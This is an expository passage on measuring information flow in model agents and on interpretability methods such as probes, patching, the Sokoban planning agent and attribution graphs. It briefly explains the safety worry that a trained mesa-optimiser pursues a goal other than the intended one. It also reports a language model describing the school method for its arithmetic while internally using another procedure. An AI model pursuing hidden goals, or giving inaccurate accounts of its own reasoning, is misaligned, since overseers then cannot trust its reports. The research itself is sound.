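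The expression $do(x)$ means that the experimenter sets $X$ to $x$, and $y$ is the state of $Y$ that follows. With a hidden source, $Y$ behaves the same way whatever value the experimenter chooses, so the flow is zero.

In the XOR system, if the experimenter sets only $X$, $Y$'s next state is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the flow is again zero. The influence appears when the experimenter also fixes $Y$'s present state, which Ay and Polani's full measure allows.

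| System | What $X$ alone tells about $Y$'s next state | Transfer entropy | Flow when setting $X$ | Flow when setting $X$ and $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| XOR | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Hidden source | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

In the XOR system, the bit belongs to $X$ and $Y$ together. Information that two sources give only in combination is called synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate it from the information that each source gives alone and the information that both give. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$,

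$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unique to each source, $R$ is redundant and $S$ is synergistic. The first source alone gives $U_1 + R$, and the second gives $U_2 + R$.

We can measure what each source tells us alone and what the pair tells us together. That makes three measurements for four unknowns, and they determine only the difference between redundancy and synergy:

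$$I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R - S$$

*Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that an older measure, co-information, is the difference between redundancy and synergy. It is therefore zero both for a system with neither and for one with a full bit of each. To calculate the two separately, Williams and Beer added a definition of redundancy. For each value of the target, they find how much specific information each source provides and take the smaller amount, then average these amounts over the target's values.

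If we treat the present states of $X$ and $Y$ as two sources of information about $Y$'s next state, the bit is unique to $X$ in the copying system and synergistic in the XOR system. Williams and Beer derived the general result in 2011 that transfer entropy is the sum of the source's unique information and the synergy, and Candadai (2021) presents it in *Information theoretic analysis of computational models*. The decomposition cannot identify a hidden source, because it uses the same recordings.

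### Following salt through a model worm

Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015), in *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, traced a stimulus from a simulated roundworm's sensors to its movement. *C. elegans* swings its head from side to side as it crawls and gradually bends its path towards higher concentrations of salt. The existing map of its 302 neurons does not show how strong most of the connections are, or even which excite and which inhibit.

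The model comes from Izquierdo and Beer's *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior* (2013). They searched the worm's wiring for short, well-connected routes from the main salt-sensing neurons to the neck motor neurons, and arrived at a circuit of ten neurons. It has two sensory neurons (ASE), two layers of two interneurons (AIY and AIZ) and four neck motor neurons (SMB). They ran 100 evolutionary searches for the unknown connection strengths and kept the 27 circuits that steered best.

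To trace information through these circuits, Izquierdo and colleagues first chose the variable that matters for the behaviour, change in salt concentration. They tested 2,200 changes, spread evenly over the range that the model worm encounters when it steers, and recorded every neuron and the neck angle over time. They needed a range of changes because the model has no noise, so with a single stimulus each neuron would do the same thing on every run and there would be no uncertainty to reduce.

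They then divided each neuron's output into 50 bins and estimated, separately for each moment, how often each combination of stimulus and output occurred. The width of the bins determines how small a difference in output counts. This matters because, in a model without noise, a neuron whose output shifts by only a millionth when the stimulus changes still carries full information if the output can be measured perfectly. Izquierdo and colleagues repeated the analysis with between 20 and 200 bins. The amounts of information changed, but the overall pattern, including which components carry more, stayed the same.

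Researchers who record from animals also need enough samples, because chance patterns in a small sample look like information. If two variables are unrelated and each has ten bins, their estimated mutual information will average nearly 0.3 bits with 200 samples and about 0.06 bits with 1,000. A common check is to shuffle the stimuli among the recordings, which destroys any real relation, and measure how much apparent information remains.

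For the best circuit, Izquierdo and colleagues applied a constant change in concentration and compared how much of the information about it reached each layer:

| Part of the circuit | Share of the information about the change |
|---|---|
| Sensory neurons (ASE) | 100% |
| First interneurons (AIY) | 80.2% |
| Second interneurons (AIZ) | 76.3% |
| Neck motor neurons (SMB) | 58.2% to 76.2%, depending on the moment |
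| Neck angle | 48.4% on average |

The left sensory neuron responds to increases in salt and the right one to decreases. Each still provides one bit about the changes it does not respond to, since its lack of response rules out half of the possibilities. The circuit combines the two signals almost entirely in the left AIY cell, and the right AIY cell carries information only about the largest increases.

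In the next layer, however, both AIZ cells carry about the same amount of information. Transfer entropy suggested that the right AIZ cell gets its information from the left one through a gap junction, an electrical link that tends to equalise the two cells' voltages. But signals from the same sensory neurons influence both cells, so the apparent transfer could have come from this hidden source instead. When Izquierdo and colleagues blocked the gap junction to test this, the information in the right cell changed substantially and the two cells no longer matched. Blocking the gap junction between the two AIY cells did not change the difference between them.

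Someone who looked only at the wiring would have expected the opposite, since the link between the AIY cells is the stronger of the two. That link transfers little information because the right AIY cell has a very negative bias, so its output hardly responds to the small voltage changes that arrive through the link.

### The gate in the neck

Salt concentration may rise as the worm's head swings to either side. To steer towards the salt, the worm must respond to the same rise in opposite ways, depending on the direction of the swing. The sensory neurons send the same signal in both cases, so the difference in response cannot come from them.

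Izquierdo and colleagues found that the neck motor neurons let information through at some points in the swing and block it at others. In the model, these neurons also receive a rhythmic input that drives the swing and pushes the motor neurons for the two sides of the neck in opposite directions. A neuron's output follows the same curve $\sigma$ as in the ring agents' networks, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Raising a neuron's total input from −0.5 to 0.5 increases its output by 0.24, but raising it from 4.5 to 5.5 increases the output by only 0.007. The rhythm keeps one side's neurons on the steep part of the curve while the other side's are on a flat part, so a change in salt mainly affects one side, and half a swing later it mainly affects the other.

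In this case the informational analysis showed what the neurons do, and their response curves explained how they do it. Izquierdo and Beer had suggested in earlier work that the flat parts of the curve make the response depend on the swing. The new analysis also measured how much information gets through at each point in the cycle. An average over the whole cycle would have hidden this gating, so it helps to estimate the information separately for each moment.

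Izquierdo and colleagues assumed that the rhythm enters at the neck motor neurons, and the location of the gate in their model depends on this assumption. They acknowledge that in a real worm the gate could be in any component that receives the rhythm, including the interneurons or the muscles.

### One pattern in many circuits

Across the 27 circuits, most connection strengths vary over nearly the whole range the searches allowed, and the circuits do not fall into obvious groups. Yet information flows through them in much the same way. One AIY cell combines the signals about increases and decreases, the AIZ gap junction evens out the next layer, and the neck motor neurons act as gates.

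Some of this similarity was inevitable, because all the circuits have the same connections and information has to pass through the same layers in the same order. When comparing the circuits, Izquierdo and colleagues also sorted each pair of AIY cells by which carried more information, which guarantees some difference between the two cells' averages. But the wiring did not force the circuits to combine the signals in only one AIY cell. Both cells could have combined them, or one could have done so and passed the result to the other. Izquierdo and colleagues note that using one cell requires the fewest parameters to have the right values. This would explain why evolution keeps finding that arrangement, and it gives biologists a prediction to test in the worm.

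Conversely, a single circuit can have several patterns of information flow. Candadai describes a study of a network that performed more than one task with the same parameters. Transfer entropy between its neurons formed a different pattern in each task. Neither the wiring nor the flow of information therefore determines the other.

### What the open loop leaves out

Izquierdo and colleagues did this analysis in an open loop, choosing the changes in concentration themselves. Because they picked the stimulus independently, no hidden source could have produced a relation between it and a neuron, so any information the neuron carried about the stimulus must have come from the stimulus. This reasoning does not extend to transfer entropy between two neurons, since the experimenter sets neither of them.

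When the worm moves freely, its head swings produce most of the changes it senses. Izquierdo and colleagues found that a freely moving model worm mostly encounters small changes, and more increases than decreases. With evenly spread stimuli, the neck angle carries the most information about these same changes. When they repeated the calculation with the mix of changes that the worm encounters, the information was more even across stimuli. How much information a component carries therefore depends on the stimuli as well as the circuit. The second calculation was still open loop, because each change occurred as often as it does in free movement but did not depend on what the worm was doing. It therefore could not show how a movement changes what the worm senses next.

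Lungarella and Sporns (2006), in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, measured transfer entropy around a closed loop in a humanoid robot whose camera followed a red ball attached to the robot's arm. While the robot tracked the ball, they found transfer entropy in both directions, from the image to the camera's motors and from the motors to the image. They then replaced the motor signal with an earlier recording, so that the camera still moved naturally but no longer responded to the ball. Transfer entropy fell sharply, although some remained from the motors to the image because moving the camera still shifted the scene.

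The loop also makes low transfer entropy hard to interpret. Lungarella and Sporns found that transfer entropy from the image to the motors peaked at 0.29 bits when the ball jumped to a new position every 5 time steps, and at 0.05 bits when it jumped every 100. When the ball stayed still in the centre of the view, they found no significant transfer entropy. The robot's control system was the same throughout, but it had nothing to correct when the ball was still, so neither the image nor the motors varied. Low transfer entropy in a closed loop may therefore mean that two parts have no connection, or that the connection works so well that nothing disturbs the system.

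### Remembering the size of an object

An experimenter can trace what enters an agent in an open loop, but in a closed loop the agent can also move information out of its network and pick it up again later. Randall Beer and Paul Williams studied a task in which this matters, and published their main analysis in 2015. In the task, which Beer explains in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, a simulated agent sees two objects fall, one after the other. It must catch the second object if it is smaller than the first and move away otherwise.

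An agent that forgot the first object could still do fairly well. If both sizes were drawn independently and uniformly from the same range, it would be right 75 per cent of the time by catching the second object when its size was in the smaller half of the range and avoiding it otherwise. The correct answer contains 1 bit of information. Each size alone gives 0.28 bits about it and the two together give the full bit, so at least 0.44 bits are synergistic under any decomposition in which redundancy cannot be negative. An agent can do better than 75 per cent only if something retains information about the first object's size until the second object arrives.

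Beer reports that evolution produced two kinds of solution, which he calls "largely disembodied" and "strongly embodied". In the largely disembodied kind, the memory is in the network. Beer and Williams calculated how much information each neuron carried over time about the first object's size, which showed where the network still held that information after the object had gone. They then traced how this information combined with information about the second object to produce the decision.

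In the second kind, the agent's body holds the memory. According to Candadai, some agents moved away from the first object to a distance that depended on its size. After the object had gone, their position carried nearly all the information about its size. An observer who recorded only the neurons might have found little trace of the first object and concluded that the agent had forgotten it.

A near-perfect relation between position and size does not prove that the agent relies on its position, because the network could hold the size as well. An experimenter could test this by moving the agent to a standard position between the two objects without changing its neurons and, in other trials, resetting the neurons without moving the agent. If only the change of position ruins the comparison, the agent relies on its position to remember the size.

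Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv showed in 2004 that an agent's actions can help it gather information as well as store it. In *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, they placed an agent at random on a grid around a signal source. The agent could sense only which neighbouring cell had the strongest signal. Its fitness was the mutual information between its starting cell and the final state of its memory. Because the starting cell was random, this mutual information measured a real flow from the starting cell to the memory, as in Ay and Polani's later measure.

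Some controllers had to follow the signal at every step, while others could move freely. The free controllers ended up with clearly more information about where they had started. They could use their memory to move to where the next reading would be most useful, which the controllers that had to follow the signal could not do.

### How the informational and dynamical accounts fit together

Beer and Williams also analysed the size-comparing agent with the attractor methods that Froese and Di Paolo had applied to their three-neuron agent. At each moment of the second object's fall, they treated the sensory input as fixed and worked out where the network would settle. Early in the fall there is a single attractor, and the network heads towards it whichever object is larger. Later there is more than one, and the network heads towards one attractor if the agent will catch the object and another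 if it will avoid it.

The two analyses agree on the timing. One neuron carries the most information about which object is larger while the catching and avoiding paths are farthest apart. This makes sense because the neuron's state can identify the larger object only if the two groups of paths give it different values.

However, neither account can replace the other. The dynamical account follows the network through a single trial and explains why it moves from one state to the next. Mutual information is not defined for a single trial, because it depends on how a neuron's state varies across many trials with objects of different sizes. It can show that a neuron's state distinguishes larger objects from smaller ones, but not what drives the neuron into that state. Beer compares the two theories to lenses and suggests asking what each reveals about the same agent instead of which is right.

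### Information that nothing uses

A neuron can carry information that has no effect on behaviour. In the worm model, the neck motor neurons always carry at least 58 per cent of the information about the change in salt, but at one point in each swing the share in the neck angle drops to 0.08 per cent. At that moment the motor neurons on the two sides are equally active, so their effects on the neck cancel out, although an investigator recording from them could still read the stimulus.

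Information measures also don't show what a signal makes the agent do. If we reversed the worm's neck muscles, it would steer away from salt, yet its neck angle would carry exactly as much information as before. Izquierdo and colleagues treat the analysis as a way to find the parts that deserve closer study, and for each of their main findings they also examined the neurons' parameters. This is a reasonable way to address the limitation in a model of ten neurons. In larger systems, researchers usually change a component's activity and see whether the behaviour changes, for example by copying activity between two runs of a trained network.

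Removing a component can also show that an agent needs less information than it normally has. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that either sensory neuron alone could in principle guide crude steering, because a neuron provides information even when it is inactive. In experiments, real worms with only the right sensory neuron could still find salt, while results for worms with only the left one were mixed.

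### Disputes about the measures

In 2016 Ryan James, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield argued that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information from one process to another. Taking account of $Y$'s past removes whatever $Y$'s past already predicts, but it also adds any information that appears only when we combine $X$ with $Y$'s past. In the XOR system, all of the information in the one bit appears only through this combination, so it is misleading to say the bit travelled from $X$ to $Y$.

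One reply is to treat transfer entropy only as a measure of improvement in prediction and to test for causes separately, which is easy in simulations. Decomposing transfer entropy into unique and synergistic information also addresses part of the objection, because it shows how much of the total comes from $X$ alone.

Transfer entropy can also miss real connections. Candadai cites a 2011 test on a simulated network with known wiring. The standard calculation, with a delay of one time step, found only 36 per cent of the true connections. A version that allowed for longer delays found 73 per cent.

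Researchers disagree about how the decomposition should define redundancy. Suppose two people each toss a coin and the target is the pair of results. Each toss gives 1 bit about every possible pair, so Williams and Beer's definition counts 1 bit as redundant and must count another as synergistic to reach the total of 2. But the two tosses give different information, so it seems more natural to say each gives 1 unique bit. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, argued that the original definition does not fully capture what redundancy means, and proposed a geometrical alternative.

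Many other measures of this kind have followed, and *From Babel to Boole* (2023) cites more than a dozen papers that propose or develop them. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) proves that definitions based on what the sources have in common cannot guarantee a decomposition with no negative parts when the sources are independent. It also notes that the task is surprisingly hard with only three sources, which is fewer than the number of neurons in even a small network.

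The dispute does not affect the worm analysis, because mutual information and transfer entropy do not depend on the definition of redundancy. The difference between redundancy and synergy does not depend on it either, and that difference was enough to show that comparing two sizes requires synergy. Someone who reports a particular amount of synergy in a network should at least check whether it holds under another definition.

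### Recent work

Two papers from 2026 apply information theory to the question of what kind of system an investigator is observing. An experimenter can use He et al.'s information distance to tell in advance whether a planned recording could settle such a question, for example whether a network has feedback.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes using a system's internal flow of information to limit what can count as an agent. Its guiding principle is that two systems with the same informational properties deserve the same description, whatever they are made of. This suits comparisons between animals, evolved networks and groups of language models, which researchers have also begun to study with information measures. But whether two systems share informational properties depends on which variables the investigator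 records. In the size-comparing task, an agent that remembers with its neurons and one that remembers with its position would look very different if the investigator recorded only their networks, but much more alike if the investigator also recorded their bodies.

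## Intervening inside a trained network

A neuron can carry information that has no effect on behaviour, so recording it is not enough to show what it does. Researchers can also change a simulated network and run it again. They can remove a component, replace its activity with activity from another input, or set its activity to a value they choose and predict what the network will do. Each of these tests supports stronger claims than decoding a variable from a recording.

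### Decoding a variable

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activity. Most probes are linear. If the activity is a list of numbers $g$, the probe gives each possible value $k$ of the variable a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and predicts the value with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights $w_k$ and leaves the network as it was. According to Barez and colleagues, work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of what networks' activity contains, such as the length of a sentence or the grammatical category of a word.

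A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. If the network's activity contains most of the raw input, the probe may be computing the variable from that input. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on the input alone and measuring how much worse it does. The network may also encode the variable without using it, and no probe can rule that out.

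### Removing a component

Removing a component, which is called ablation, tests whether the network needs it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes three common ways to do this: setting the component's activity to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a different input.

The value used to replace a component's activity can change the result. Suppose the activity always lies between 9 and 11, and later parts of the network work properly only within that range. Setting it to 0 could ruin everything the network does, even though the component carries very little information about the input. Setting it to 10 removes that information while keeping the activity within its usual range.

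### Patching

In patching, researchers run the network on two inputs that lead to different outputs, usually called clean and corrupted. They save a component's activity from the clean run, insert it into the corrupted run at the same place, and let the rest of the network continue from there. The score is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

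If the clean output is 4, the corrupted output is 0 and the patched output is 3, the score is $(3-0)/(4-0)$, or three quarters. This component's clean activity is enough to restore three quarters of the effect, with everything else as it was for the corrupted input.

A component that restores three quarters of an effect when patched is not necessarily responsible for three quarters of it. Suppose components A and B carry the same signal, and the output is 4 if either of them carries it and 0 otherwise. Patching either one alone restores the whole effect, so their scores add up to 200 per cent. Yet removing just one of them from the clean run changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. If the output instead requires both components to carry the signal, patching either one alone restores nothing, but removing either one reduces the output to 0. Researchers who use only one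 of these tests can miss components that matter.

Cirillo and colleagues give a real example of scores that do not add up. They trained an image network to recognise sounds from pictures of their frequencies, then ran it on a recording of rain while inserting activity from its run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching one module in the first block of layers raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753, enough to change the network's answer. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third block also changed the answer. They conclude that these early layers are responsible for the prediction. But an early patch affects every later layer, so the early layers may only supply the details that later layers need to recognise a vacuum cleaner.

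The score also depends on how researchers measure the output. They might use the difference between the logits, the raw scores that networks often produce, for two answers. A difference of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98.2 per cent for the right answer, a difference of 3 to 95.3 per cent, and a difference of 0 to 50 per cent. The patch that restored three quarters of the effect measured by logit difference therefore restores 94 per cent of it measured by probability.

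Finally, patching can only identify components whose activity differs between the two inputs. If the inputs are "6 + 9" and "6 + 8", a component that detects addition problems has the same activity in both, so it scores zero even if the network could not add without it.

### Writing in a value

Patching copies activity from a real run, so researchers can use this method without knowing what the activity means. Writing a value into the network tests a claim about meaning. If a pattern of activity represents a move to the left, adding that pattern should make the agent move left. Almost any large disturbance could change the agent's behaviour, but the claim predicts this particular change. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of adding a random pattern of the same size.

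Researchers have used all these methods on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. This work is one of the most complete examples of research that began by describing behaviour and then found the mechanism behind it.

### An agent that seemed to plan

The player in Sokoban can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on levels with four boxes and four targets. They used model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that no part of the agent was designed to predict how the board would look after a move. The best all-round network had three layers with 32 channels each, where a channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The network ran through its three layers three times before every move and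 kept its state from one move to the next.

Guez and colleagues called their approach "behaviourist". They did not look for a plan inside the network but tested for three things they would expect of any agent that plans:

- **Coping with new situations.** The agent solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. With seven boxes instead of four, its success fell by only 3.5 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for a smaller version.
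- **Learning from few examples.** After training on only 10,000 levels, the agent did 6.5 per cent worse on new levels than on those it had trained on. The gap was 33.5 per cent for the smaller version.
- **Using extra time.** When the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

The third result is the most suggestive, because the board does not change while the agent stands still. But extra time could also help an agent that has no plan. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, so the network might need several passes to combine information from distant parts of the board. Guez and colleagues recognised the general problem when they asked what we should say about a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, since it would pass the same tests.

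### Plans in the agent's activity

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of the same design and examined its internals. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that this agent might represent a plan square by square, using two variables: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each variable can be up, down, left, right or never.

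Each probe for these variables had only 160 weights, which mapped the 32 numbers at one square to five scores. These probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than probes that read the board itself. Probes that also read the eight surrounding squares did little better than the one-square probes, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for five steps and applied the probes after each of the 15 extra passes through the network. The decoded plan became steadily more like what the agent went on to do. This supports the idea that extra time improves a plan, but the plan could still have been a by-product of whatever process chose the moves.

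To test this, they built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent would normally solve by the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels where the two routes were for the agent and 200 where they were for a box. Each set of 200 consisted of rotations and reflections of 25 original designs.

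| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns did surprisingly well, probably because disturbing the squares on the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it. Success is therefore measured more fairly by the difference between the two patterns' results, which is large everywhere except for box routes in the first layer. The researchers wrote in only the first step of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the new plan itself.

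### A variable that predicts but does not control

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on their own copy of the agent. They used standard difficult levels instead of specially built ones, and collected 24,000 cases. Their method also changed the activity more precisely. If $h$ is the activity and $p$ is the probe's pattern for a direction, they replaced $h$ with

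$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

which raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level $\alpha$ and does nothing if the score is already higher. If $\alpha$ is 30 and the score is 12, for example, the change adds exactly 18 to the score.

The probe for the agent's direction predicted its future moves fairly well, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds.) But writing a new direction into the network changed the agent's action as intended only 7 per cent of the time. The probe for the boxes' directions had an F1 score of 86, and writing in new box directions changed the action as intended 49 per cent of the time. From the predictions alone, both variables would have seemed important.

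Some of the failures with boxes happened because the agent would not make a push that would obviously ruin the level. The success rate for boxes rose to 82.5 per cent when Taufeeque and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. This correction is reasonable, but it gives the intervention three chances instead of one.

The weak result for the agent's direction seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90 per cent, but the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues blocked a whole route at every step, in levels where the agent had an obvious alternative, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan for a single square in ordinary levels.

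Taufeeque and colleagues also used the probes to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The agent seems to have learned to do this to gain time to plan, because the game did not allow it to stand still. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved about 60 per cent faster per step during circles than at comparable times. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Without this evidence, an observer could easily take the circles for a fault that training had failed to remove.

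### From probes to parts

A probe can combine activity from any number of channels, including some that merely happen to vary with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) therefore examined all 96 channels of the 2024 network individually. They found 59 that directly represent future movement and called them path channels. For example, a "right" channel is active at the squares from which a box will move right.

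They tested this by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting them recompute their activity from a single view of the board. This disturbs the network less than switching the channels off would. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. There were more path channels, which could explain some of the difference, so the researchers also repeated the test on random sets of 37 path channels. The share of levels solved still fell by 41.3 per cent.

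They then wrote new moves into the channels. Changing the path channels for boxes and the agent together produced the intended move 88.1 per cent of the time. Changing the channels that represent the next move worked more than 98 per cent of the time, but this is poor evidence of planning because those channels feed directly into the choice of action.

Once the researchers had identified the channels, they could read much of the planning procedure from the network's weights. The important weights are in kernels, small grids that determine how activity at one square affects the surrounding squares on the next pass.

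1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Others extend the pieces. In a "right" channel, one kernel passes activity to the next square on the right, so a path grows forward from a box. Another passes it to the left, so a path grows backward from a target. Weaker kernels turn corners by passing activity to a channel for a different direction.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same kernels pass this back along the path, which removes routes that lead nowhere.
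4. If two directions compete for the same square, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger remains active.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the last step with a level in which a box could go down then right, or right then down. Normally one route soon suppressed the other. When they removed the kernels that connect the two channels, both routes stayed active.

This account also explains why the agent prefers short routes. Paths grow only a few squares on each pass, so a shorter route usually connects its box and target first and then suppresses the other. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The path channels do not represent length, though an observer would naturally suppose that the agent compares the routes' lengths, especially since training penalised every step.

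The agent had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares. In the long corridors of larger boards, the activity would have to travel much further, and the researchers also predicted that stronger extension kernels would keep these longer paths stable. After they multiplied the kernels' weights by 1.4, the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. This is only one level, but a wrong account of the kernels would have been unlikely to suggest the right change.

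The explanation is incomplete. The researchers could not find a clear role for 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the channels outside the plan did some harm. They analysed one network in detail but found the same main components in four others.

### Whether the agent searches

The three teams' findings are more consistent than their descriptions of them. Bush and colleagues thought the agent formed plans in a way that strongly resembled searching from both ends at once. The 2024 study defined search more strictly, as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this. They found no representation of a plan's value, and they found that the benefit of extra time was unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

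In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues make the boldest claim, that the agent is a mesa-optimiser. In AI safety, this term means a trained system that pursues its own goal by internal reasoning, and the worry is that this goal might differ from the one its developers intended. They argue that activity in the path channels resembles a value, because targets strengthen it, obstacles weaken it and the agent takes the path with the strongest activity.

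The agent considers alternatives and rejects some of them, which goes well beyond what Guez and colleagues' tests could show. But it can choose a route because that route connected first, not because the network rated it more highly, so it is still doubtful that the agent searches under the stricter definition. More experiments on the network may not settle this, because researchers largely agree on what its parts do, and the remaining question is mostly which procedures should count as search.

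### A language model's account of its own arithmetic

Researchers can ask a language model, unlike the Sokoban agent, how it reached an answer, but the reply can be misleading. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When the researchers asked how, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and adding the tens.

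The researchers found a different procedure inside the model. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another computed the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

They traced these paths with an attribution graph, a method that *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains. Researchers first train an auxiliary network, much like a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's computation in terms of features. The features' contributions add up, so researchers can calculate how much each feature contributed to each later feature and draw the results as a graph from the prompt to the answer.

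Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own method of doing the arithmetic. The explanation is therefore another behaviour with its own mechanism, not a report from an observer inside the model, and researchers have to explain it separately from the arithmetic.

The answer alone could not have revealed the discrepancy, because both procedures give 95. Wrong answers might have helped a little: 85 could result from either a forgotten carry or a poor estimate, but 105 would be hard to explain as a forgotten carry.

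The evidence for the two paths is stronger than the evidence that the model never carries. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. The model could be carrying in the part the graph misses. Each graph also describes only one prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast this with their own analysis of weights, which applies to every input.

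Interventions can support a graph in the same way they support a probe. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found features for Texas between the question and the answer. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had memorised the answer to the question, replacing the Texas features should not have produced California's capital.

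*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* applies the same reasoning to a medical question. Researchers described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, headache and nausea and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It could have reached this answer through a superficial association between words or by first inferring a diagnosis. The graph showed features for pre-eclampsia, although the prompt did not mention the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented. This is good evidence that the model used a diagnosis to reach its answer in this case, but the intervention cannot show whether doing so amounts to understanding.

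### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Researchers who find a mechanism in a trained network usually have no independent way to check it, because nobody designed the network. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by testing neuroscience's methods on a chip whose design was already known.

The ablation results show one way the methods failed. Disabling some transistors stopped one video game from starting but not the others. The chip's transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program can use, although the usual reasoning would treat each of these transistors as specific to the game that failed. Disabling one can stop Donkey Kong but not another game merely because only Donkey Kong needed that operation during the test. The result correctly shows what happens when a transistor is disabled,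 but it is a poor guide to what the transistor does.

Krakauer and colleagues blamed the failure on the lack of any hypothesis about behaviour, and the Sokoban research gives their reply some support. The Sokoban researchers knew what the agent had to work out and guessed how it might represent a plan before they removed or changed anything inside the network. They also knew that each number in a channel belonged to a particular square, which made the guess much easier to test.

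Another reply is that a chip may be a poor model of a brain. Engineers understand a chip by grouping transistors into simple circuits, and these into larger units. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain has such a hierarchy. If it does not, a method that failed on the chip might work better on a brain, or the brain might be even harder to understand. The same uncertainty applies to trained networks, since training does not require them to be organized into distinct units.

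Neither reply undermines Jonas and Kording's main recommendation, which is to test methods on systems whose workings are already known. Interpretability researchers can do this by building a known procedure into a network's weights and checking whether their methods recover it.

### Choosing between circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to account for some behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs of a network responsible for a task. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced three tests for proposed circuits in their study of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Let $M$ be the whole network, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $F(X)$ the task score after researchers ablate everything outside $X$.

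- **Faithfulness.** The circuit does the task about as well as the whole network, so $F(C) \approx F(M)$.
- **Completeness.** Removing any set of components $K$ from the circuit has about the same effect as removing it from the whole network, so $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$.
- **Minimality.** Every component in the circuit matters, at least after the removal of some of the others.

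The network with duplicate components A and B shows why all three are necessary. Suppose it also contains a component C that does nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: removing A leaves 0, but the whole network still gives 4 | Yes |
| B | Yes | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: each matters once the other is gone |
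| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | No: C never matters |

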